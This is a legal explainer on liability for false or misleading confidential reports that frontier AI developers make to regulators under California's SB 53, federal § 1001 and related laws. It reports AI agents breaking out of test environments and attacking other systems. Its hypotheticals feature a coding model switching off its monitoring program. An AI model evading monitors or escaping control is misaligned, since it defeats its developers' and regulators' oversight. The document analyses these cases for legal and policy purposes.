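# Liability for false or misleading confidential statements to AI regulators

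## What developers report in confidence, and what makes a false report punishable

Liability for false or misleading confidential statements to AI regulators is the legal exposure an AI company faces when it lies to or misleads a government body in a report the public cannot read. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Laws passed in California, New York and the European Union now require these companies to tell the authorities some of what they know about the dangers of their models. They provide part of this information in confidential reports, summaries or answers that go only to a regulator.

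### The internal-use summary

The plainest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Under the act's text, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million the year before. The developer must send the summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

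The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A summary might report that the company tested whether an internal coding model could evade its monitoring, how often the model succeeded, and what the company changed afterwards. It might also report much less, because the act doesn't specify what a summary must contain. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a comparison of four regulatory frameworks, points out that developers owe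 the state only summaries, not the underlying evaluation data, methods or incident logs.

Developers submit internal-use summaries through an online portal. The portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists the summaries and incident reports as the two kinds of filing that the office takes in confidence. Few people will read the summaries, because the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It is less clear what those staff should do with them. The act requires the office to review incident reports and, from 2027, to produce a yearly anonymised digest of them, but neither duty covers internal-use summaries.

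The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request state agencies' documents. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such a limit, and they wrote that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if released. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and substituting the confidential summary. Their other concessions included an exemption for good-faith statements and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee still considered the summaries particularly important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release and the public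 transparency reports cover only released models.

### Incident reports, formal requests and voluntary disclosure

Besides their periodic summaries, developers file a report when an incident occurs. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report its date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use played a part. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the deadline as 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) and 2 to 15 days under European rules, depending on the harm. Advisers convened by California's governor in 2026 want a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,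 Anthropic releases*.

California's definition of an incident has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold so that more events like these qualify. With the threshold this high, a developer that wants to keep an awkward event from the regulator may not need to lie if it can decide that the event falls outside the definition.

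Developers sometimes report information because a regulator requests it. The European Commission can ask developers for information and for access to their models for evaluation. Kodama and Chen quote a warning in Commission guidelines that companies outside the EU's voluntary code of practice should expect more such requests. In the United States, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A false answer to a precise question should be easier to prove than a false summary, because the question establishes what the developer was talking about. But Kwon and Casper note that officials have to know what to ask for and whom to ask.

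Developers also tell governments things that no law compels, for instance when a government testing body examines a model before its release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts the state's plans with "the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington". In a voluntary setting, a developer is free to say nothing, but it can still be liable for lying. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to required documents, and the federal false statements statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, also covers voluntary statements.

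The usual reasons for keeping these reports confidential are trade secrets, security and candour. An account of how a company trains and monitors its best model would help competitors, and an account of where the monitoring fails would help thieves and hostile states. SB 53 lets developers redact even their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. People also write more frankly about a near miss when they don't expect their account to become public. But a developer inclined to distort the truth gets the same confidentiality as a frank one.

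### The parts of a false-statement rule

Rules against deceiving the authorities vary in wording but share most of their elements. The examples in the table concern a fictional company that uses an unreleased coding model internally. The model switched off a monitoring program three times in 200 test runs.

| Part | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The developer told the regulator something definite | The company writes in its quarterly summary that the model has never interfered with monitoring |
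| Falsity | The statement is untrue as worded | The test logs record three cases of interference |
| Misleading impression | The words are true but leave the reader with a false belief | The company writes that its latest 50 runs showed no interference; all three cases came earlier |
| Omission | The developer left out a fact that the reader needed | The summary covers tests of hacking ability at length and leaves out the monitoring tests |
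| Materiality | The matter could influence the regulator's decision | Three cases of interference might lead officials to step in; a wrong date for the tests would not |
| Mental state | What the speaker knew or intended | The executive who approved the summary had read the logs, or had never asked for them |
| Enforcer | Who may bring the case | Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a researcher who sees the logs cannot |
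| Penalty | What the developer stands to lose | The company pays up to $1 million for the violation |

Outright falsehoods like the one in the first row are probably a regulator's smallest concern. Safety reports rely on words such as "adequate", "robust" and "low", which are hard to prove false, and a competent lawyer would remove the word "never" from the draft. The sentence about the latest 50 runs is the more realistic danger, and a law that punished only untrue wording would not cover it.

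Omission is a difficult case because silence alone is not a statement, and it becomes an offence only when someone has a duty to speak. In California, a developer that sends no summary breaches the separate duty to transmit one. If it sends a summary that leaves something out, it has made a statement, and the dispute would be over whether the omission makes the rest misleading. The federal statute goes further and makes concealing a material fact an offence in itself.

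Materiality is hard to apply to the internal-use summary. A statement is usually material if it could influence a decision of the body that receives it. A faked trial result, for example, could influence a drug regulator's decision on whether a drug may go on sale. The Office of Emergency Services does not approve or refuse anything based on a summary, and SB 53 does not define "materially". A developer's lawyers could therefore argue that there was no decision to influence. They would probably lose, since an official who knew the truth could at least have alerted the Attorney General, but they can make the argument because the legislature gave the office so little to do.

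Criminal and civil rules tend to differ on mental state. Section 1001 punishes only knowing and willful falsehoods, and the possible penalties include prison. California's SB 53, a civil law, has no explicit knowledge requirement, but it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The executive in the table who never asked for the logs may have sincerely believed that the monitoring had worked, which would defeat a charge of knowing falsehood. Under SB 53, her sincerity would not be enough if a reasonable person in her position would have checked the logs. Mental state is harder still to judge in large companies, because the engineer who knows about the three runs and the executive who approves the summary may never have spoken to each other.

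### Why internal use is the hard case

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent. If the model is on sale, a sceptic can open an account and test this. Kwon and Casper list the sources of information that a release creates: users report problems, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about the results and competitors look for weaknesses. None of these people needs the developer's cooperation. Kwon and Casper say that a model kept inside the company generates none of these signals, so the regulator relies on what the company passes on. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has on-site inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data.

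Testing the released version is a poor substitute for testing the internal one, which may behave quite differently. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and let internal systems do things no customer's chatbot would be allowed to do, such as edit experimental code or launch training runs.

Internal models also change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the assessment may no longer describe the system. To prove that a statement about the system was false, the Attorney General would have to establish what was true of one version on one date, and the company may hold the only copy of that version, if it kept one. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted originals of published documents for five years, but it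 has no matching rule for the assessments behind a confidential summary.

Kwon and Casper overstate the silence a little. The breakouts of 2026 happened during testing, and an attack on another company's systems can leave traces on machines that the developer doesn't own. Employees are another source of information, and SB 53 protects some of them when they report violations. But a breakout is evidence only of a failure that has already happened and has reached systems outside the company. A model that deceives its monitors within the company's own network leaves no such traces.

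SB 53 was supposed to involve some checking. It grew out of an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. For internal-use summaries, that power to verify is mostly missing. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either the California or the New York law for checking a summary against what actually goes on inside the company. The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November 2026 would add independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment, but the legislature has yet to act on them.

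That leaves the threat of a penalty. On the standard economic account, a penalty deters in proportion to its size multiplied by the probability that someone discovers the falsehood and proves it. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the probability of detection may be very low for a model that nobody outside the company can examine. Carmakers and the operator of a nuclear plant have given regulators false reports about matters that outsiders could not easily see, and their cases are the best available evidence on whether a penalty can substitute for outside checking.

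## The federal false statements statute

The most severe punishment an American developer risks by lying to a regulator comes from 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a criminal statute on false statements to the federal government. Prosecutors use it often. TRAC's *Statements or entries generally*, a tally of federal court cases, counts 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions in fiscal 2026 through March 2026. None of the leading cases involves an AI company, so lawyers advising developers have to reason from cases about bank loans, mortgage forms and interviews with federal agents.

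### What prosecutors must prove

A person can commit the offence in three ways: by concealing or covering up a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", by making a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement, or by making or using a document that he knows contains such a statement. Courts treat spoken and written statements alike, so a false sentence in a developer's report could support either a false-statement or a false-document charge.

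The Sixth Circuit's *False Statements to the United States Government*, a set of model jury instructions from the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, lists five elements of the false-statement charge that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt: the defendant made a statement, it was false, it was material, the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, and the statement pertained to a matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government. For concealment, prosecutors must instead show that the defendant had a duty to disclose a fact and hid it by acting in a way intended to deceive.

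"Knowingly and willfully" means that the speaker must know that the statement is false and that his conduct is unlawful, although he needn't know which law he is breaking. The Supreme Court has never defined "willfully" for this statute. The Sixth Circuit takes its definition from its own 2021 decision in a campaign finance case. The speaker doesn't have to know that the matter is federal. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), a man gave false answers on a security questionnaire for his employer, a defence contractor, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew a federal agency would rely on his answers.

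A jury may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Sixth Circuit, for example, upheld the conviction of a man who had ignored a high probability that a food stamp application contained a falsehood. An executive who suspected a problem and avoided asking for the test logs therefore risks conviction.

Under § 1001, a statement is material if it could influence an agency's decision or function, even if it fails to. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case about false statements on federal mortgage documents, the trial judge had told the jury that the statements were material. The Supreme Court held that the jury must decide materiality, as it does every other element. A year later, Congress added the word "materially" to the false-statement part of the law, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Statements or entries generally*.

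Juries and appeals courts take materiality seriously. ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Distinguishes “Bad Acts” From “Crimes” In Reversing False Statements Conviction* describes a case in which the appeals court reversed a conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved materiality, even though it called the defendant's conduct malicious and a waste of public time. But the argument that the agency had no decision to influence is weaker under the federal statute than in California, because an agency that only studies risks still has a function that a false report can disrupt.

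### Penalties and the guilt of companies

An individual faces up to five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, caps felony fines at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. The cap for organisations is half of California's civil maximum of $1 million, though prosecutors can charge each false statement as a separate count.

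The same fines statute alternatively allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence, which could matter much more to a large company. If a false report let a developer keep using a model that brought it $40 million, the maximum fine would be $80 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find the facts that raise a criminal fine above its ordinary maximum. Prosecutors would have to prove how much of the $40 million came from the lie, which would be difficult if the model's only users were the company's own researchers. A company that makes false statements also risks exclusion from federal contracts, which could cost a developer with defence customers more than the fine.

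Federal courts attribute employees' acts and knowledge to their company, because a company can't form an intention itself. Under this rule, which goes back to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company is guilty if an employee of any rank commits the crime within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. A company policy against lying is not a defence in itself. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company can be guilty even when its employee disobeyed express instructions.

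This rule works well when one employee both knows the truth and writes the falsehood, but less well when the knowledge is spread among several people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury add together what several employees knew, but that case concerned a bank's failure to file currency reports. Courts have been more reluctant to find an intent to deceive by combining the knowledge of people who each meant no harm. If an engineer knows about a failed test and the executive who signs the report doesn't, prosecutors will look for one person who knew enough, and that may be the engineer. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, a person who willfully causes someone else to make a false statement is as guilty as if he had made it himself. An engineer who gives an unsuspecting executive results that hide the failure can therefore commit the crime, and the company can be liable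 through him.

In practice, companies often leave the case before a jury hears it. When prosecutors charged Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, and four of its executives with misreporting loans to federal regulators, the court dismissed the bank before trial and only the executives faced the jury. Prison for individuals is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, but sentences vary widely. Patrick Daley Thompson served four months for false statements to bank regulators (Howe, *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges*). A client of the law firm McCarter & English received six years in the Wilmington Trust case, where the charges also included fraud and conspiracy.

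### Which reports the statute reaches

The statute doesn't require an oath, a signature or a legal duty to report. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in May 2025, describes a case in which a jury convicted two currency dealers of making false statements in unsworn interviews with federal agents. The dealers had sold Iraqi dinars by spreading rumours that the currency was about to soar, but one of them told the agents that he or she had never promoted the dinar as a good investment.

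The statute very likely covers what AI developers volunteer to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre within the Commerce Department. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an agency has jurisdiction over a matter when it has the power to exercise authority in it, as opposed to matters peripheral to its business. Rodgers had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. Neither agency had asked him for anything, but the Court found that their power to investigate was enough. Testing AI models is central to CAISI's work. A developer's lawyers could reply that a body which tests models by agreement has no "authority" to exercise. No court appears to have decided the point, but *Rodgers* makes that a weak argument.

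The statute may also reach statements to private evaluators. The Sixth Circuit notes that a false statement need not go directly to the federal government, or even reach it. If CAISI hired an outside firm to test a model and the developer lied to the firm about which version it was testing, prosecutors could argue that the lie pertained to CAISI's work, much as Yermian's lies to his employer pertained to the Defense Department's.

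The statute covers fewer statements to Congress than to agencies. In the legislative branch, it applies only to administrative matters, including documents that the law requires people to submit, and to authorised investigations and reviews. It probably would not cover a developer's informal letter to a single senator outside any committee inquiry.

Section 1001 doesn't normally apply to a report to a state agency, but it can when the state is carrying out a federal programme. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), a water plant operator in Oklahoma sent the state health department false readings of how cloudy the drinking water was. The Tenth Circuit applied § 1001 because the state was enforcing the federal Safe Drinking Water Act and the Environmental Protection Agency kept the power to step in. The Ninth Circuit declined to apply it in *United States v. Facchini* (1989), where people had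 lied to Oregon's employment office to get unemployment benefits. Federal money helped to run the office, but the court required a direct relationship between the lie and an authorised function of a federal agency.

A confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services looks much more like *Facchini*. Only state law requires the summary, and no federal agency supervises how the state handles it. The office administers federal disaster grants, but those grants have nothing to do with AI models. The result could change if the developer sent the same summary to CAISI, or if it met its incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal reporting scheme that the state had approved, as SB 53 allows. The result is less clear if California forwarded a report to a federal agency on its own initiative. The false statement would then have reached the federal government, but a court that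 followed *Facchini* might say that the matter was still California's when the developer made the statement.

Only federal prosecutors can bring a charge under § 1001. People harmed by a lie to a federal agency have tried to sue under state law instead, but *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) severely restricts such suits. Patients injured by bone screws in their spines claimed that a consultant had helped the manufacturer deceive the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the screws' intended use, and that the FDA would otherwise have kept the screws off the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced the claim. It reasoned that policing fraud on a federal agency was the agency's job, that the FDA had the powers to do it, and that companies afraid of state juries would send the agency far more paperwork than it wanted.

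Someone injured by an AI model would face the same obstacle if her case rested entirely on the developer's having deceived CAISI. She might answer that CAISI doesn't approve models and has nothing like the FDA's powers to investigate and punish, so her suit would have less of a federal scheme to disrupt. *Buckman* doesn't bar ordinary injury claims, which rest on what a manufacturer owes the injured person. It also concerns only fraud on federal agencies, so it doesn't directly settle claims that a developer deceived a state office.

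### True statements that mislead

Under the literal-truth defence, a true statement can't be criminally false, even if it misleads. The defence's best-known source is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a perjury case. A lawyer asked a witness in a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. He replied that his company had once had an account in Zurich. That was true, but it hid that he had once had a personal account as well. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

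A regulator who reads a quarterly summary is in a weaker position than that lawyer, because the developer chooses the subjects, the figures and the order, and the regulator may not be able to ask a follow-up question. The Court in *Bronston* remarked in a footnote, reproduced in Federal Tax Crimes' *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (2025), that the law is harsher on fraudulent statements, where the speaker himself selects and arranges the true facts that create a false impression. That seems to leave room for prosecuting a misleading report under § 1001.

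Most courts haven't read § 1001 to cover statements that are misleading but literally true. In *United States v. Moses* (1996), the Fifth Circuit refused to uphold a § 1001 conviction for a statement that was true on its face. Jack Townsend, who writes *Federal Tax Crimes*, had written in his tax procedure textbook that such statements could violate § 1001, but he corrected the passage in 2025 after reading the later cases. Courts keep the literal truth defence narrow, however, and the Justice Department's tax manual describes it as applying only where the statement was undisputedly true.

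In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court strengthened the defence under a related statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which covers false statements made to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and various lenders. Thompson, the alderman who served four months, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. The bank failed, and the FDIC took over its loans. When a company collecting the debt billed him about $269,000 with interest, he disputed the balance and said he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him, and the lower courts upheld the conviction, reasoning that his statements were at least misleading.

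All nine justices rejected that ground. They reasoned that "false" means "not true", and that a misleading statement can be true. Congress had written "false or misleading" into many other laws but had left "misleading" out of this one. One example from the oral argument was a surgeon who tells a patient that he has done a hundred of these operations, when 99 of the patients died. His statement is misleading but true. The fictional company's claim about its latest 50 test runs is misleading in the same way.

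Thompson's conviction could still survive, because the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether his statements were false in context. Justice Alito gave the example of a girl who eats all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says "I ate three". Her statement is literally true, but as an answer to that question it means that she ate only three, which is false. Thompson conceded that his words would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000. Regulators therefore have a reason to ask precise questions, since a statement that is literally true on its own may be false as an answer to a precise question.

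*Thompson* covers § 1014, and the Supreme Court hasn't said whether § 1001 works the same way. Baker Botts' *When Is Misleading Not False* predicted that the ruling would affect prosecutions under other false-statement laws. The strongest textual argument against extending it is that § 1001 also covers "fraudulent" statements and has a separate clause on concealment. The word "fraudulent" supports that argument less than it appears to, because the Sixth Circuit defines a fraudulent statement as an untrue one that the speaker knew was untrue and intended to deceive with, which is a narrower category than a false statement. Like § 1014, § 1001 doesn't contain the word "misleading". Townsend suspects that *Thompson* makes the literal-truth defence "at least marginally more palatable" in § 1001 cases. The Department of Justice has already cited *Thompson* in one such case, the dinar case, but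 only for the proposition that context matters.

*United States v. Brown* (1998) gives prosecutors a way round the defence. The Sixth Circuit upheld a conviction for a falsehood that the defendant had only implied, holding that someone who uses an official document also asserts whatever the rules behind it necessarily imply. Someone who submits a form whose rules require a complete list of failed tests would therefore also be asserting that the list is complete. The holding is of little use for reports whose contents no rule specifies.

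### Unclear reporting rules

*United States v. Harra* (2021), the Wilmington Trust case, suggests how much an undefined term, here "past due", can help a defendant. The bank lent money to property developers for two or three years at a time. When a loan reached its end date and the borrower couldn't repay it, the bank often treated the loan as current as long as the borrower kept paying interest and an extension was under way. Such loans piled up after the 2008 financial crisis. At one point the bank reported $8.5 million of past-due loans, when the total including the expired loans was $296.6 million.

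Federal regulators required banks to report loans that were "contractually past due", but didn't say how to treat one bank's loans, whose contracts let it extend them repeatedly without telling anyone. Another regulator had published an answer on its website suggesting that an informally extended loan was not past due. The trial judge ruled that the reporting rules were clear and kept the jury from considering that answer when it decided whether the reports were false. The jury convicted all four bank executives on every count.

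The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, reversed the false-statement convictions. It held that when a reporting requirement is ambiguous, prosecutors must either show that their reading is the only reasonable one or prove the statement false under every reasonable reading. The government conceded that the reports were true on the bankers' reading, and it had no evidence that this reading was unreasonable. McCarter & English's *McCarter Achieves Significant Victory at the Third Circuit for Former Wilmington Trust* gives the result as acquittal on 16 counts and a new trial on two.

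The judges based the rule on fair warning, the principle that people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. They also held that bad intent cannot make up for the lack of a falsehood. In an earlier case, *United States v. Castro*, a man told a federal agent what he thought was a lie about where some money came from. Because of an undercover operation he didn't know about, his story was accurate, and the court overturned his conviction. An executive who means to deceive a regulator but happens to write something true has not committed this offence.

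Other courts might have ruled less favorably for the bankers. Several circuits have reached conclusions similar to the Third's, but the text on FindLaw cites two decisions that suggest otherwise. One is *United States v. Camper* (2004), a Ninth Circuit case about a question on a security clearance form. It suggests that prosecutors can succeed by showing that the defendant understood an ambiguous question as the government meant it and gave an answer that was false on that reading. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so a developer there can't rely on *Harra*.

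The dinar dealers also argued, unsuccessfully, that their answers to the agents had been ambiguous rather than false. The Eleventh Circuit said that a defendant can escape a false statement charge if the agents asked an unclear question, but he can't "wriggle out of the same charge through an evasive answer". This fits reasonably well with *Harra*, where the regulators had written the unclear words. A developer that picks a vague term for its own report has a weaker claim that the government failed to warn it.

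### Silence and the duty to disclose

A concealment charge against a developer that omits unfavorable information would require a duty to disclose, which courts have been reluctant to find. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal official asked his agency's ethics office whether he could go on a golf trip with a lobbyist and didn't mention all of the lobbyist's dealings with the agency. Prosecutors argued that once he began to speak, he had to disclose every relevant fact. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, and pointed out that lawyers routinely tell clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing.

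The duty must also be specific. The Ninth Circuit reversed a concealment conviction in *United States v. White Eagle* (2013) because the regulation didn't specify what kind of information the employee should report, or to whom. A law that requires "a summary" of risks without listing its contents may have the same defect. Voluntary reports to CAISI usually carry no disclosure duty unless another federal rule creates one. A developer can therefore leave a frightening result out of a voluntary report without committing concealment, as long as the report says nothing false.

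### One sentence in four versions

Suppose the fictional company with the unreleased coding model sends CAISI a quarterly report that includes the sentence "No internal model exceeded our risk threshold in any evaluation this quarter." Under the company's safety policy, a model exceeds the threshold if it switches off its monitoring program in more than 1 percent of test runs. The company could write that sentence in four quite different situations.

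**The sentence is untrue.** In the company's only evaluation, the model switched off the monitor in three of 200 test runs, or 1.5 percent. The head of safety read the result but wrote the sentence anyway because she didn't want CAISI to ask for more tests. This is a straightforward violation. Her reason for lying helps to prove materiality, since it shows she expected the truth to affect what CAISI did. Prosecutors would still have to prove she knew it was unlawful to lie in a voluntary report, and they would want a message or a witness to show this. The company would be guilty too, because she wrote the report as part of her job and for the company's benefit.

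**The sentence is true because the worrying test was postponed.** Informal trials in March suggested that the model would fail, and a manager moved the formal evaluation to April, so no evaluation in the quarter produced a score above 1 percent. A message from the manager saying "let's wait until the report is out" probably wouldn't be enough for a conviction. It would prove that he meant to mislead CAISI, but under *Castro* that intention doesn't make a true statement false. Nor does the delay count as concealment, which requires a duty to disclose that the company didn't have. CAISI could have improved the prosecutors' position by asking whether the company had any reason to expect that a model would exceed the threshold, because a bare "no" would have been false.

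**The sentence is arguable because "exceeded" is undefined.** This time the company did 1,000 test runs in five batches of 200. The model switched off the monitor three times in the worst batch (1.5 percent) and eight times overall (0.8 percent). The safety policy doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to each batch or to the whole series. If CAISI had asked in its questionnaire whether any model "exceeded" its threshold, the company would rely on *Harra*, and prosecutors would have to show that no reasonable person could apply the threshold to the whole series. If the company chose the word, prosecutors would answer that it can't use its own vagueness as a defense. They would also cite the phrase "any evaluation", which suggests that each batch counts.

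The most useful evidence would be an internal message in which an engineer described the worst batch as "over the threshold" and the report's author agreed. In the Ninth Circuit, *Camper* suggests that such a message might settle what the company understood the word to mean. Under *Harra*, it would show only what the author believed, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the other reading was unreasonable. I expect many prosecutors would decline this case, because they would have to persuade a jury beyond a reasonable doubt and the company wrote the threshold itself.

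**The sentence is wrong, but the company believes it.** The model switched off the monitor in three of 200 runs, but a faulty script recorded those runs as passes. The head of safety saw a score of zero and reported it. Her statement is false and material, but she has committed no crime because she didn't know it was false. She could be guilty if a colleague had warned her that the script was losing failures and she told him not to look into it, since a jury could then find deliberate ignorance. If an engineer had noticed the fault and passed on the clean score to protect the project, he could be guilty of causing the false statement, and the company could be guilty through him.

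Suppose everyone was honest and the company discovers the fault in May. The report was false when the company sent it, but nobody knew that at the time, and § 1001 doesn't create a duty to correct it. If the company repeats the old figure in its next report, it makes a new statement that it knows is false.

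## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

A false summary that goes only to a state office probably escapes § 1001, so the consequences depend mostly on state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law with an almost identically worded ban on false and misleading statements. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

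### What California's ban covers

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their own frontier AI frameworks.

These subjects cover most of a safety report. A developer would break the ban by claiming that its monitoring catches every sabotage attempt when it knew of failures, or that it had run all the tests promised in its framework when it had skipped some. The ban doesn't cover statements about smaller harms, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers, because those harms fall below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk.

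That threshold also creates a gap for incident reports. If a company loses control of a model and one person dies, the company has to report a critical safety incident, but one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. A company that lied about the cause could argue that its report wasn't about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could respond that any loss of control is relevant to how the company manages that risk, and could also sue the company for failing to report the incident as the act requires.

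The ban's text does not limit it to public statements, and the surrounding provisions suggest that it covers confidential ones too. The next provision, on redactions, applies only "when a frontier developer publishes documents", so the drafters knew how to limit a rule to published documents. The duty to send internal-use summaries comes immediately before the ban. The ban therefore covers a false internal-use summary, a false answer to an official on the telephone, or a misleading remark in a newspaper interview.

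The ban is probably safest from a constitutional challenge when it applies to confidential reports. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, but the lead opinion treated § 1001's ban on lying to government officials as legitimate. A developer sued over a misleading blog post would have a better free-speech argument than one sued over a misleading confidential summary.

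### Who pays the penalty

The part of the ban about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A company that has trained a frontier model and earned $500 million or less in the previous year can therefore break the ban without facing a penalty under SB 53. This exception could matter for the companies that outsiders know least about. A well-funded start-up that keeps its best model for its own research has little to sell, so it may stay below the revenue threshold for years. It does not have to send the state internal-use summaries. It must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it lies in a report or never files one.

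The Attorney General might try suing such a company under California's Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. The Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices, but the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and a court might doubt that a confidential report to a state office is a business practice.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The act doesn't define a violation. If a summary contains five false sentences, the Attorney General could claim five violations, and the company would reply that it committed only one because it sent one document. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, can't.

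A civil case would be much easier to prove than a federal prosecution, because the Attorney General only has to show that the statement was more likely than not false or misleading. But the stakes are lower, since the penalty falls on the developer and no executive goes to prison.

### From perjury to a civil penalty

California came close to a harsher rule with SB 1047, a broader bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from their models. Its original version would also have required a senior officer to certify compliance to a new state agency every year under penalty of perjury, which carries two to four years' imprisonment in California.

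Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and other opponents warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their models. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake doesn't count. He was mostly right about the law. Opponents could point to a section of California's Penal Code that treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, but courts have accepted honest belief as a defence. Still, an officer who certified that her company had adequate safeguards would have been swearing partly to a scientific judgement that nobody could make with much confidence, and a cautious lawyer would have told her to qualify every statement.

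In August 2024, amendments replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. Wiener maintained that opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision, but he said a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying to the government. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month for other reasons, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether their uses were risky.

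The perjury provision would have frightened executives more than SB 53 does, because SB 53 carries no threat of prison. But the perjury provision would not have covered statements that mislead without being false, since California's Supreme Court held in *In re Rosoto* (1974) that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads. SB 53 does cover such statements.

Wiener's second bill relied on civil penalties, initially of up to $10 million, and legislators weakened it shortly before the final votes. The version of September 5, 2025 added the good-faith exemption, cut the maximum penalty tenfold and switched to confidential summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis lists other changes. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which also made false statements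 harder to discover. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, so the penalty no longer applied to some companies.

Together, the lower maximum penalty and the lower chance of detection weaken deterrence by more than the tenfold penalty cut alone. Suppose, for illustration, that public assessments and audits would have given a false claim a 20 percent chance of being discovered and proved. With a maximum penalty of $10 million, the developer's expected loss would have been up to $2 million. If confidentiality lowers that chance to 5 percent, the expected loss under the final act, with its $1 million maximum, is at most $50,000, one-fortieth as much. However, confidentiality may also have persuaded some companies to write things that they would have kept out of a public document.

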